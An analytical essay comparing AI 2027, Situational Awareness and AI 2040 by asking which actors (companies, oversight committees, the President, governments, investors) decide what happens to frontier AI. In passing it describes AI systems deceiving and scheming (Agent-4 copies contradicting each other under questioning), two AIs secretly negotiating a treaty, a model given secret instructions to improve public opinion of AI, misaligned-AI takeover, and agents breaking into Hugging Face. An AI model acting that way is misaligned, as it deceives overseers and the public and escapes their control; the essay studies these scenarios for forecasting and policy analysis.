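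The same shift happens more slowly in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. The larger team questions isolated copies about their past research and catches them contradicting each other, which finally persuades the leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The visiting researchers are the story's clearest example of outsiders changing what happens to the best model, though they can do so only after the insiders let them in.

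By February 2028 OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. It offers him three options, which are holding back, racing to defeat China or making a deal, and he chooses to race. In July the Chinese model DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, and the two AIs work out the treaty that ends the arms race. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, so American officials can still refuse the deal, but they no longer come up with the next step themselves.

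AIs thus make many of the decisions in both endings, and the main difference is whose wishes they carry out. A footnote to the race ending compares the two using C. S. Lewis's term "conditioners" for those who get to shape all later generations. The conditioners are the copies of Agent-4 and their Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and the members of the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

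### The background actors

AI 2027 has many characters outside the silo (its word for the group with access to the best models). They appear often but seldom affect what OpenBrain builds.

| Actor | Appearance in *AI 2027* | Effect on OpenBrain's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters | 10,000 people demonstrate against AI in Washington in late 2026 | None |
| Investors | The stock market rises 30 percent in 2026 and is in a historic boom by August 2027 | They keep supplying money and never refuse it |
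| Rival American companies | They push for immediate regulation of OpenBrain in July 2027 | None; they are "too late", because OpenBrain has the President's support |
| The public | OpenBrain's net approval is −35 percent in July 2027, with 25 percent approving and 60 percent disapproving | None at the time |
| Outside evaluators | They receive Agent-3-mini a week before its release and find that someone could adapt it to help amateurs design a bioweapon | None; the release goes ahead |
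| Congress | It subpoenas officials, executives and alignment researchers in October 2027 | None directly; the subpoenas add to the pressure before the vote |
| Foreign governments | They hold summits and demand a pause in October 2027 | None directly |
| Supporters of a treaty | Most Americans favour negotiating with China in November 2027, in the race ending | None; the President sides with OpenBrain's leaders |
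| Leaders of rival companies | They do not sue when the government makes them sell most of their computing power, in the slowdown ending | Large; OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent |

Public anger in this story mostly leads to financial help. In August 2027 the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, then turns back to the race with China. In the slowdown ending, Congress sends payments to people who have lost their jobs, and in 2028 both parties promise them a basic income. That May the public finally gets a small version of Safer-4, which has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

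Some of these omissions are more believable than others. Protests of 10,000 people seldom stop anything, and a hearing rarely produces a law within a month. It is harder to believe that investors would never hesitate over a company that 60 percent of the public dislikes and the President has considered nationalising, or that a finding of extreme bioweapons risk wouldn't delay a product by even a week. The evaluators' result reaches officials, who think that terrorists with the model's weights might destroy civilisation, but everyone relies on OpenBrain to keep the weights on its own servers, even though China stole Agent-2's weights only five months earlier.

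The most consequential entry in the table is that the leaders of five AI companies don't sue when the President closes their AGI projects. After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain loses its lead because it has spent a month building a weaker but safer model. The President rescues it with the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. He closes the AGI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's computing power from twice DeepCent's to five times. According to a footnote, this is possible because the companies' leaders cooperate. They accept token payments and bring no lawsuits, and in return they and many of their staff join the enlarged project.

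### "Basically the only actor that can stop them"

AI 2027 says that only the executive branch can stop OpenBrain, and a footnote explains that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop". Some of these obstacles would last longer than others. Congress is no longer out of the loop after the leak in October. Its deference depends on which party controls Congress, and many members of the opposition already want to stop AI. But Congress is still slow, and since the leak and the vote both happen in October, that is enough to prevent a new law.

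It is less convincing as a reason to leave out the courts. When officials first consider seizing the rival companies' data centres, in August, another footnote warns that the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. So a lawsuit could obstruct the most important thing the President does in the slowdown ending, even though courts are supposedly too slow to stop OpenBrain. The two footnotes can be reconciled, because courts can issue some orders quickly even when their final rulings are slow. Within days, a judge can order the government to leave a company's property alone while the case continues. The rival companies would have strong reasons to ask for such an order and could easily afford the lawyers.

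AI 2027 may be right that the chief executives would prefer a share of power to a lawsuit. In that case the outcome depends on five people accepting an offer, and the courts play little part only because nobody sues. If just one large company refused the offer and won in court, OpenBrain would have less computing power to regain its lead. The footnote on Congress and the courts also lists favours the White House can do for OpenBrain, including overriding state legislation, so OpenBrain's leaders evidently think the states could cause them trouble.

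OpenBrain's own staff could also have slowed the company down. In June 2027, when AI already makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast, removing the human researchers would still slow research by 50 percent. A strike would have slowed OpenBrain more than DeepCent is ever slowed by American cyberattacks, which reduce its speed by 25 percent at first and 40 percent later. The staff soon lose this power, because by September they can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing. Nobody in the story considers a strike over safety, so under the rule for inaction, not striking doesn't count as a decision. But for a few months the staff, and not only the executive branch, could have made a large difference.

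The President, who can stop OpenBrain, also relies on interested parties for advice. In February 2027 technology leaders talk him out of nationalisation. In November, in the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. By the end of the year most senior officials are coming to trust Agent-5 as an adviser. The executive branch has the power to act in the scenario, but it gets its information largely from OpenBrain and OpenBrain's AI, which may explain why it uses that power little better than an uninformed Congress would.

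### Evidence of outside influence

Several passages don't fit the picture of a few insiders deciding everything. In October 2027 the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but "backs off after intense employee protests". Most of these employees sit on no committee, yet they prevail against the one institution that is supposed to be able to stop the company. The chief executive they keep in place goes on to propose the compromise that lets Agent-4 continue at almost full speed. The protesters are still insiders because they work for OpenBrain, so the episode extends influence from a few leaders to the staff, but not to the public.

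People outside the company also influence decisions without doing anything. In March 2028, in the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee has to decide whether its members may use Safer-3 to help their preferred candidate win the presidential election. It gives both major parties equal access. Some members have high ideals, some fear a whistleblower, and the committee expects that Congress, the public and the courts "wouldn't react well" if it chose the winner. If it had expected them to do nothing, it might well have fixed the election. The removal test misses this influence because no judge or voter has acted.

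An appendix discusses how long such restraint would last. Once people realise how much power the committee has, they will demand that it hand control of the AIs to democratic institutions, and the committee will have to agree or end democracy. Congress could do little against a united committee, which would have every AI in government, industry and the military on its side. If the committee split, Congress could have real influence. The appendix presents both outcomes as plausible. On this account, elected institutions can return to the story in 2028, but only if insiders disagree.

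The writers repeatedly deny that the scenario is a recommendation. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they describe the good ending as muddling through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and add that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it. This is good evidence that they don't approve of rule by committee, but it has no bearing on whether they expect it. Lifland told AXRP that many details are individually unlikely, but that the team tried to describe what they thought most likely on the most important matters, including the government's involvement.

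Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, draws a stronger conclusion in "Ten people on the inside", a section of Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that if AI advances this fast, there will be no time for a grassroots safety campaign or even legislation. Safety will then depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team's skill, and how much the other employees "grumble/revolt" when it behaves irresponsibly. He therefore opposes campaigns urging safety-conscious people to leave AI companies, and wonders whether more of them should join. He presents these as his own opinions and tells readers to check the career advice with people who have thought about it more.

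The argument depends on the words "this fast". The scenario takes AI from automating most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within 2027, and its writers think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, it would last until the end of 2031. By then, American voters would have elected a president and two Congresses, and most lawsuits would have reached a verdict. Alexander sees large benefits in involving more people. He thinks that if companies had to publish their safety cases, the formal arguments that a system is safe to use, hundreds of people would examine their plans instead of tens.

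### How the writing shaped the cast

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with a little help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of 2024, and the three of them worked on every part of the story. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the narrative, while Romeo Dean, working part-time, prepared the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last. More than 100 people commented, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

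The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them, and then went back to October 2027 to write a more hopeful one. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted two endings partly to see what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. This order of work helps explain why one vote carries so much weight. A second ending that starts from the same events needs a point where a small change makes a large difference, and a close vote in a small committee is ideal. A new law or a gradual change in public opinion would have required rewriting the preceding months.

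Writing one period at a time may also have kept outsiders in the background. Lifland described the general problem. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely event will leave it out every month, and the story will be too normal. Over 30 months, the chance of at least one such event is about 60 percent. He thought the team had probably included too few extraordinary events.

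Outside interventions are often unlikely in any given month. A court probably won't block a data centre, a stock market crash probably won't cut off a company's funding, and Congress probably won't pass an emergency law. A company's leaders, by contrast, decide something about their best model every month. A forecaster who repeatedly picks the most likely next event will therefore tend to write a story about the company, even if the combined chance of some outside intervention is high. The AI 2027 team knew about this problem and tried to correct it, but the surprises they included are mainly a theft, a leak and a scheming AI, all of which originate inside OpenBrain or among people who have penetrated it.

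### How its pace compares with events

In February 2026, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), assessed its forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the pace of each measurable quantity with the scenario and found that overall progress was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. In a later note, using data up to July 2026, they raised the 65 percent figure to about 75 percent.

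The average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was only 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the scenario's prediction of 85 percent. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would raise the average from 65 to 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories.

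They also used the result to move the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* places its main acceleration about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it becomes August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in computing power and staff would push the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

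A critic in Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The project's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that drives the plot, was only 17 percent of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections. That is a fair point about the companies' growth, but it doesn't answer the objection about research.

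After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the measure that had been furthest behind the scenario is now five months ahead of it. As recently as August, the AI Futures Project had reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. At the time, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his colleagues now expect it in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

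They reached these dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and staff estimates of the help they get from AI point to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's figure, and a later date if the futures must also match the weaker acceleration of May. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. Still, the scenario's timing looks much better in December 2026 than it did in February.

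AI 2027's assumptions about who makes the key decisions have been tested much less than its other predictions, because those for 2025 are mostly about what AI can do, how much money companies earn and how many chips they have. OpenBrain doesn't withhold its best model until January 2027, and the President doesn't consider nationalisation until February.

The case for a single company as protagonist depends partly on one of the graded predictions, OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the real lead among the top American companies was more like zero to two months. If that were true in the story, a rival could have its own Agent-4 by November 2027, and a committee that governed only OpenBrain could not settle the world's future by a 6–4 vote. The President could still do so by imposing the same rules on every American company. A closer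 race therefore strengthens the case for treating the executive branch as the protagonist instead.

The writers' own proposals have moved in the same direction. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. Ideally, they want all the companies to pause together and governments to follow with an international agreement.

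## Close reading: company and state in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published ten months before *AI 2027*, makes the US government the most important actor in its forecast. It opens with AI companies competing for electricity and chips. By the end, a few hundred of their researchers have moved to a secure site to build superintelligence for the national security state.

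### The few hundred who understand

Situational Awareness opens with the line "You can see the future first in San Francisco." Aschenbrenner explains in a note that he used public sources, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", and he doesn't claim to have secret information. He asks readers to trust him because he belongs to the small group that understands AI, and he offers to tell them "what we see". He suggests that the group's members may one day be as famous as Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, physicists who helped create the atomic bomb.

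His time at OpenAI supports this authority. He worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and he thanks both of its former leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, for formative discussions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis, it did so because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak. The job also makes his criticism of the companies more credible. In *IV. The Project*, the *Situational Awareness* chapter on the government's role, he writes that he usually favours private business over government, and felt the same way about AGI until he joined an AI lab.

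Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he could imagine a national security official reading the series and deciding "This requires action." An AI governance expert told the magazine that the series was a big achievement but its ideas were not new. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. The series is therefore good evidence of what well-connected people there believed in 2024, but it adds less independent support for those beliefs than its length suggests.

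Aschenbrenner trusts the group mainly because its members trusted the trendlines and correctly predicted recent advances in AI. This is a reasonable argument about technology, but it supports his political forecast much less. He reports that most of his San Francisco friends were surprised by the idea of a government project and "simply haven't considered the possibility". They agreed once he explained it, but they had no record of predicting what Washington would do.

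### How the protagonist changes

| Chapter | What drives events | Role of the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| I. From GPT-4 to AGI | Growth in computing power and better algorithms | They build each new model |
| II. From AGI to Superintelligence | Hundreds of millions of AIs that automate AI research | Their research speeds up |
| IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster | Revenue and investment | They buy chips, data centres and electricity |
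| IIIb. Lock Down the Labs | Chinese espionage | They fail to protect their secrets |
| IIIc. Superalignment | The unsolved problem of controlling AI smarter than people | They face it while competing with each other |
| IIId. The Free World Must Prevail | Rivalry between the United States and China | Their lead becomes a national asset |
| IV. The Project | The US national security state | They merge into a national effort |
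| V. Parting Thoughts | "a few folks behind the scenes" | Many of these people work for them |

Hardly anyone makes a decision in the early chapters of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects computing power and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. Over four years, each would improve 100-fold, and the two together 10,000-fold. He also expects gains from turning chatbots into agents. He then expects an intelligence explosion to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which is a progress multiplier of at least ten in the terms of *AI 2027*. The companies do all this work, but no executive makes a choice that another would have made differently. Aschenbrenner portrays the companies as making choices only when he starts to criticise them.

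### "No startup can handle superintelligence"

In *Lock Down the Labs*, the *Situational Awareness* chapter on security, Aschenbrenner argues that the companies are close to handing AGI to China. He writes that thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, though only dozens at each company need the details of any given breakthrough. Google DeepMind rated its own protections at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and he says keeping out North Korea would take level 3. He thinks stolen algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

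*Situational Awareness* blames competition for much of the companies' weak security. If strict security slowed research by 10 percent, a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its rivals, so even well-meaning managers might neglect it. If all the American companies adopted it, none would lose ground to another, and the country would keep a lead that it would otherwise lose to theft. A law requiring strict security at every company would therefore solve the same problem without a government takeover.

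Aschenbrenner doesn't think such a law would be enough. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably steal an AGI's weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. The chapter contains some evidence against this. He praises trading firms for keeping secrets that a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation, and his examples of successful state hacking include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. But the trading firms don't face the full effort of a foreign intelligence service, and he concedes that the government's record is imperfect.

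His other objection is that a chief executive in command of superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. He adds in a footnote that this wouldn't require the employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. He has little faith in the companies' own safeguards, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and he was back within days.

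The AI lab is hard to read as the hero of *Situational Awareness*, which compares a startup building superintelligence to Uber improvising an atomic bomb. *Situational Awareness* credits the labs with turning an academic science project into a commercial success, but doesn't treat that success as qualifying them to build superintelligence.

But the people in the labs remain important. The government project's core team would consist of a few hundred AI researchers, and the companies might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Aschenbrenner calls this "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that he probably knows everyone who could plausibly run the project, or knows someone who knows them. He adds that for the next few years, "the fate of the world rests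 on these people". His heroes are members of a social circle who start out in the companies and expect to keep working under the state.

### Investors, Congress, regulators and courts

Investors and customers pass the removal test, because without their money computing power would stop growing and the expected 10,000-fold improvement over four years would shrink to at most the 100-fold that comes from algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and models to be trained on a $100 billion cluster by 2027 or 2028. He treats this money as another trendline, and in his story no customer rejects a product and no investor sets conditions. Investors and customers also become less necessary once the government steps in, because Congress then appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and most civilian uses of superintelligence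 have to wait until the emergency is over.

Situational Awareness gives Congress a role because the government's AGI project needs trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner also wants Congress to act as a check. He notes that it didn't know about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. But he never considers what would happen if Congress refused the money, so its role is mainly to fund the project rather than to decide whether it goes ahead.

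Officials who control exports and power permits have more influence on Aschenbrenner's forecast than AI regulators do. He calls licensing and safety standards for AI a "category error" and thinks regulation would suit a world in which AI developed more slowly. By his estimate, American export controls roughly triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the *Situational Awareness* chapter on China, he complains that environmental reviews and permits can delay American power projects for a decade, which is one reason he thinks China could build larger clusters. Removing either the export controls or the permit requirements would change the race.

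Aschenbrenner relies on courts to justify government control, although they decide nothing in the series. He argues that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for centuries, while nothing comparable restrains a chief executive. This is difficult to reconcile with his case against regulation, which is that the situation will change every week while safety standards have to pass through a bureaucracy. Courts are no faster than regulators, so if an intelligence explosion outruns regulators, it will probably also outrun the judges who are supposed to restrain the project's leaders.

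Aschenbrenner calls a government project "inevitable" whatever anyone thinks of it, which creates a further problem for the test. If he is right, removing one person's decision wouldn't prevent the project, so the story has no individual protagonist when the next step is that a government project exists. But he leaves open when it will start, which allies will join and whether its leaders will be competent. If the next step is a competent project that starts early enough, the few hundred people who see it coming, for whom he is writing, matter a great deal.

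### The forecaster as an investor

Aschenbrenner also invested in the boom he had forecast. In July 2024 he launched a hedge fund, named after Situational Awareness, with about $225 million. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fund bought shares in data centre operators, memory chip makers and power suppliers rather than in AI model developers. This made sense for someone who expected the state to take over the labs, because a government project would also need chips and electricity.

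The fund grew very fast and then nearly failed. It had reportedly borrowed enough to hold about four dollars of investments for each dollar of its investors' money, so a 17 percent fall in prices would wipe out about two thirds of that money. When AI infrastructure shares fell in July 2026, lenders demanded repayment, and the fund had to sell most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports a loss of 65 percent for the third quarter but a gain of 88.5 percent for the year through September. The fund was still up for the year because it had gained 439 percent before the crash (Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*). An investor with $100 in the fund in January would have had $539 before the crash and about $189 afterwards, while someone who invested $100 just before the crash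 would have been left with $35.

Reports of the fund's size differ. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) describes a fall from $45 billion in assets to around $10 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives more than $20 billion before the crisis, perhaps because that figure excludes borrowed money. Hedgeweek puts the fund at more than $10 billion in November 2026, mostly in private investments, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Dina had reported in August, in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*, that the fund had sold the stake, so either it sold only part or one of the reports is wrong. Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had stopped borrowing, though Hedgeweek reports that he has discussed starting again.

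A bet this large is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believes his forecast. It also gives him a reason to persuade others, since his shares gain value when more investors agree with him. The Anthropic stake also involves a personal connection. According to Varun, Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

The 2024 series describes capital only as flowing into AI. The July crash showed that lenders and falling share prices can force a forecaster to sell within weeks, even one who is right about the technology. The crash is much weaker evidence that markets can steer AI development. When a fund sells existing shares to Citadel, no money leaves the companies that issued them. Lower share prices would affect what those companies build only if the drop made it harder for them to raise new money.

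### The government project by late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become "somber" around 2026 or 2027, and the government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. That deadline has not passed. He was vague about what would count, since "some form of" government project might mean little more than large defence contracts. He predicted more firmly that the leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and that their core researchers would move to a secure location. These predictions are easier to check.

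The merger had not happened by late 2026. That November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Hedgeweek, which a company on the verge of being absorbed into a national laboratory would not do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the state cared about the company's models, but the two were opponents rather than partners in a joint project.

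Government policy has also gone against some of Aschenbrenner's advice. He insisted that the core infrastructure for AGI must stay under American control and out of the hands of Middle Eastern dictators. In May 2025 the US government agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced American chips, part of what Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the "Gulf chip pivot". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is developing a technical roadmap for security with more than 50 participants, including lab decision-makers and national security leaders. Some of the cooperation he wanted is therefore happening without a government takeover.

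Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and private spending have been much more accurate. Varun quotes a *New Yorker* article by Stephen Witt listing several that have come true: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, and AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Dubach adds that Meta ordered ten gas plants for one planned data centre, after Aschenbrenner had argued that American natural gas was the way to power the largest clusters. Private companies made this progress without the wartime mobilisation he thought would eventually take over.

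*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to the series, accepts that AGI is achievable and militarily essential but disputes that a state takeover follows. The objection seems right, because a government that badly wants a technology can buy, regulate or subsidise it without running the laboratory. Aschenbrenner's main evidence is that the United States ignored Covid and the atomic bomb for months, then mobilised suddenly. But in both cases the government eventually acted on a huge scale. Governments have handled climate change badly for decades, and he cites it himself when he argues against relying on an AI treaty.

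The political forecast has become more demanding since 2024. Aschenbrenner originally expected superintelligence by 2030, two or three years after the project began, and wrote that the government would "dearly need those couple years" to prepare. In his November 2026 letter to investors, he moves the date up to 2028. If the project starts in 2027 or 2028, it will have about a year at most. He also predicts that the frontier companies' combined revenue will exceed $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, according to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Tencent technology news article. A government that waits until then will have to take control of some of the largest businesses in the world, whose customers and shareholders will have a lot to lose.

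### The race with China

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage, and that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. He compares this military advantage to the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years helped it destroy the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much.

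*Situational Awareness* argues that a close race is extremely dangerous because neither side can risk stopping when its models behave strangely. It therefore wants the United States to be far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which a two-year lead would allow but a two-month lead would not. It calls a treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. It proposes that the United States, once it has won, offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects.

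Kannegieter (2024) argued early on, in *AI Timelines and National Security*, that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI were decades away, there would be time for slower and less dangerous policies. This objection is now much less convincing, given how fast AI advanced in 2026.

Faster progress doesn't answer the other objections. A large lead makes a pause possible, but the project's leaders still have to choose to pause, and officials who have spent years describing every month as vital to national survival may not want to give up six months. If China believes that an American project will leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to sabotage the data centres before the project succeeds. Aschenbrenner wants to protect them against attack, but doing so could confirm China's fears.

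Predicting the race could help cause it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders probably did not yet take AGI fully seriously, and he called this the "saving grace" of American security. A Manhattan Project for AI would be likely to change their minds. He replies that China would notice anyway, once AI was replacing software engineers and American companies were building trillion-dollar clusters. That may be true, but Beijing would have less reason for alarm if companies were building data centres to sell subscriptions than if the US government were building them to win a war.

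## Comparison: scenarios in which other actors decide

Fifteen months after *AI 2027*, four of its writers and two new colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments make the choices that a company and its oversight committee made in the earlier scenario. In scenarios by other writers, investors or employers decide, or nobody does. When the removal test is applied to *AI 2040*, the next step is still what happens to the most capable models. In scenarios about jobs or political power, the models are mostly on sale already, so the next step is what happens to the economy or the state.

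### *AI 2040*: governments take over

In the first two years of *AI 2040*, actors outside the companies achieve very little. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare that it "doesn't really change the situation". The companies would race in much the same way without it, so the act fails the removal test.

By 2028, AI dominates the presidential election. Data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's summary (Hamamoto, 2026). The candidates argue over several plans, and the winner carries out the one they campaigned for. The table uses Hamamoto's account of the writers' estimates. Takeoff here means the time from an AI that can automate coding to one that could take over the world.

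| Plan | What the United States does | Who controls the pace | Length of takeoff | Writers' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | Governments | About 6 years | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | The president | 2–3 years | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | Domestic regulators | About 1.5 years | 8–25% |
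| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | The leading company | About 1.1 years | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | The companies | About 1 year | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt | Governments | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland's median estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI is 72 percent under Plan A and 25 percent under Plan D, though he has little confidence in the exact figures. Although so much depends on the choice of plan, voters don't seem to be the protagonists. *AI 2040* leaves the winner of the election unnamed, and it follows Plan A because that is the plan it recommends. If a president chose the same plan without an election, everything after 2028 could stay as written.

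The decisive turn comes in 2029, when the president proposes international cooperation and China accepts. Under the resulting deal, owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's facilities. All new training runs stop while engineers install devices that can detect training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power.

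Government control is possible in this scenario because computing power is concentrated, which is also one of the premises behind a company protagonist. *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so two governments can tell those firms to supply only licensed customers. Officials would have no concentrated hardware to inspect if a few clever people could build superintelligence on ordinary computers.

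When research resumes in 2030, the companies have to publish almost everything about how they train models, or "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios. Conversations with customers remain private because they run in separate data centres, where slow connections between the chips make training very inefficient. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. Removing one company's decision from the scenario would then change very little, since its competitors would know how to build nearly the same model.

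The companies still do most of the technical work. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic, describes private companies solving the alignment problem step by step while regulators set a low minimum standard. But the two governments also cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together, so officials decide how capable the next generation may be. When another critic asked for more structure, a writer at the AI Futures Project replied that, beyond transparency and a threat to destroy computing power, nations would have to "muddle through" case by case.

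Kokotajlo asked on Lawfare's podcast how the Supreme Court could tell whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it didn't know how the AI was trained or what it was doing. Publishing the research would give judges something to examine, but courts still don't have a leading role, because governments make the decision at every main turning point between 2027 and 2040.

Users can choose among many similar products, whose disclosures Kokotajlo compares to food ingredient labels in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments still control much of the economy. They limit growth to one doubling a year through tradable permits for computing power, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Most people live on a state dividend funded by permit fees.

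A small number of people may still make the important decisions. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the plan to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. In *AI 2027*, about 250 insiders knew what Agent-2 could do, so the numbers are similar. The larger change is that everyone else can see the research.

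### What happens if the deal fails

Slowing research while the world keeps building data centres is also dangerous, because if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calls this problem "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times more computing power would make research about three times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times faster. A takeoff that would have taken a year could then take about five weeks.

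To prevent this, *AI 2040* includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either government can use kill switches to destroy the data centres built since the deal began. As a cruder safeguard, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would presumably destroy the chips first. Both governments would lose their new computing power, ideally without a war.

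The writers worry more about politics than about cheating. One member of the team, replying to a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's review of objections, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040. The team gave a secret project only about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040. If the deal has a 15 percent chance of happening, the top of the range in the table, and a 50 percent chance of lasting, the chance that it both happens and lasts is 7.5 percent.

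Kokotajlo recommends that governments decide but does not expect them to. 80,000 Hours gives odds of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". Lawfare's interviewer reported that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, and lowered Plan D from 30 to 20 percent, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Even with Plan A in place, he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

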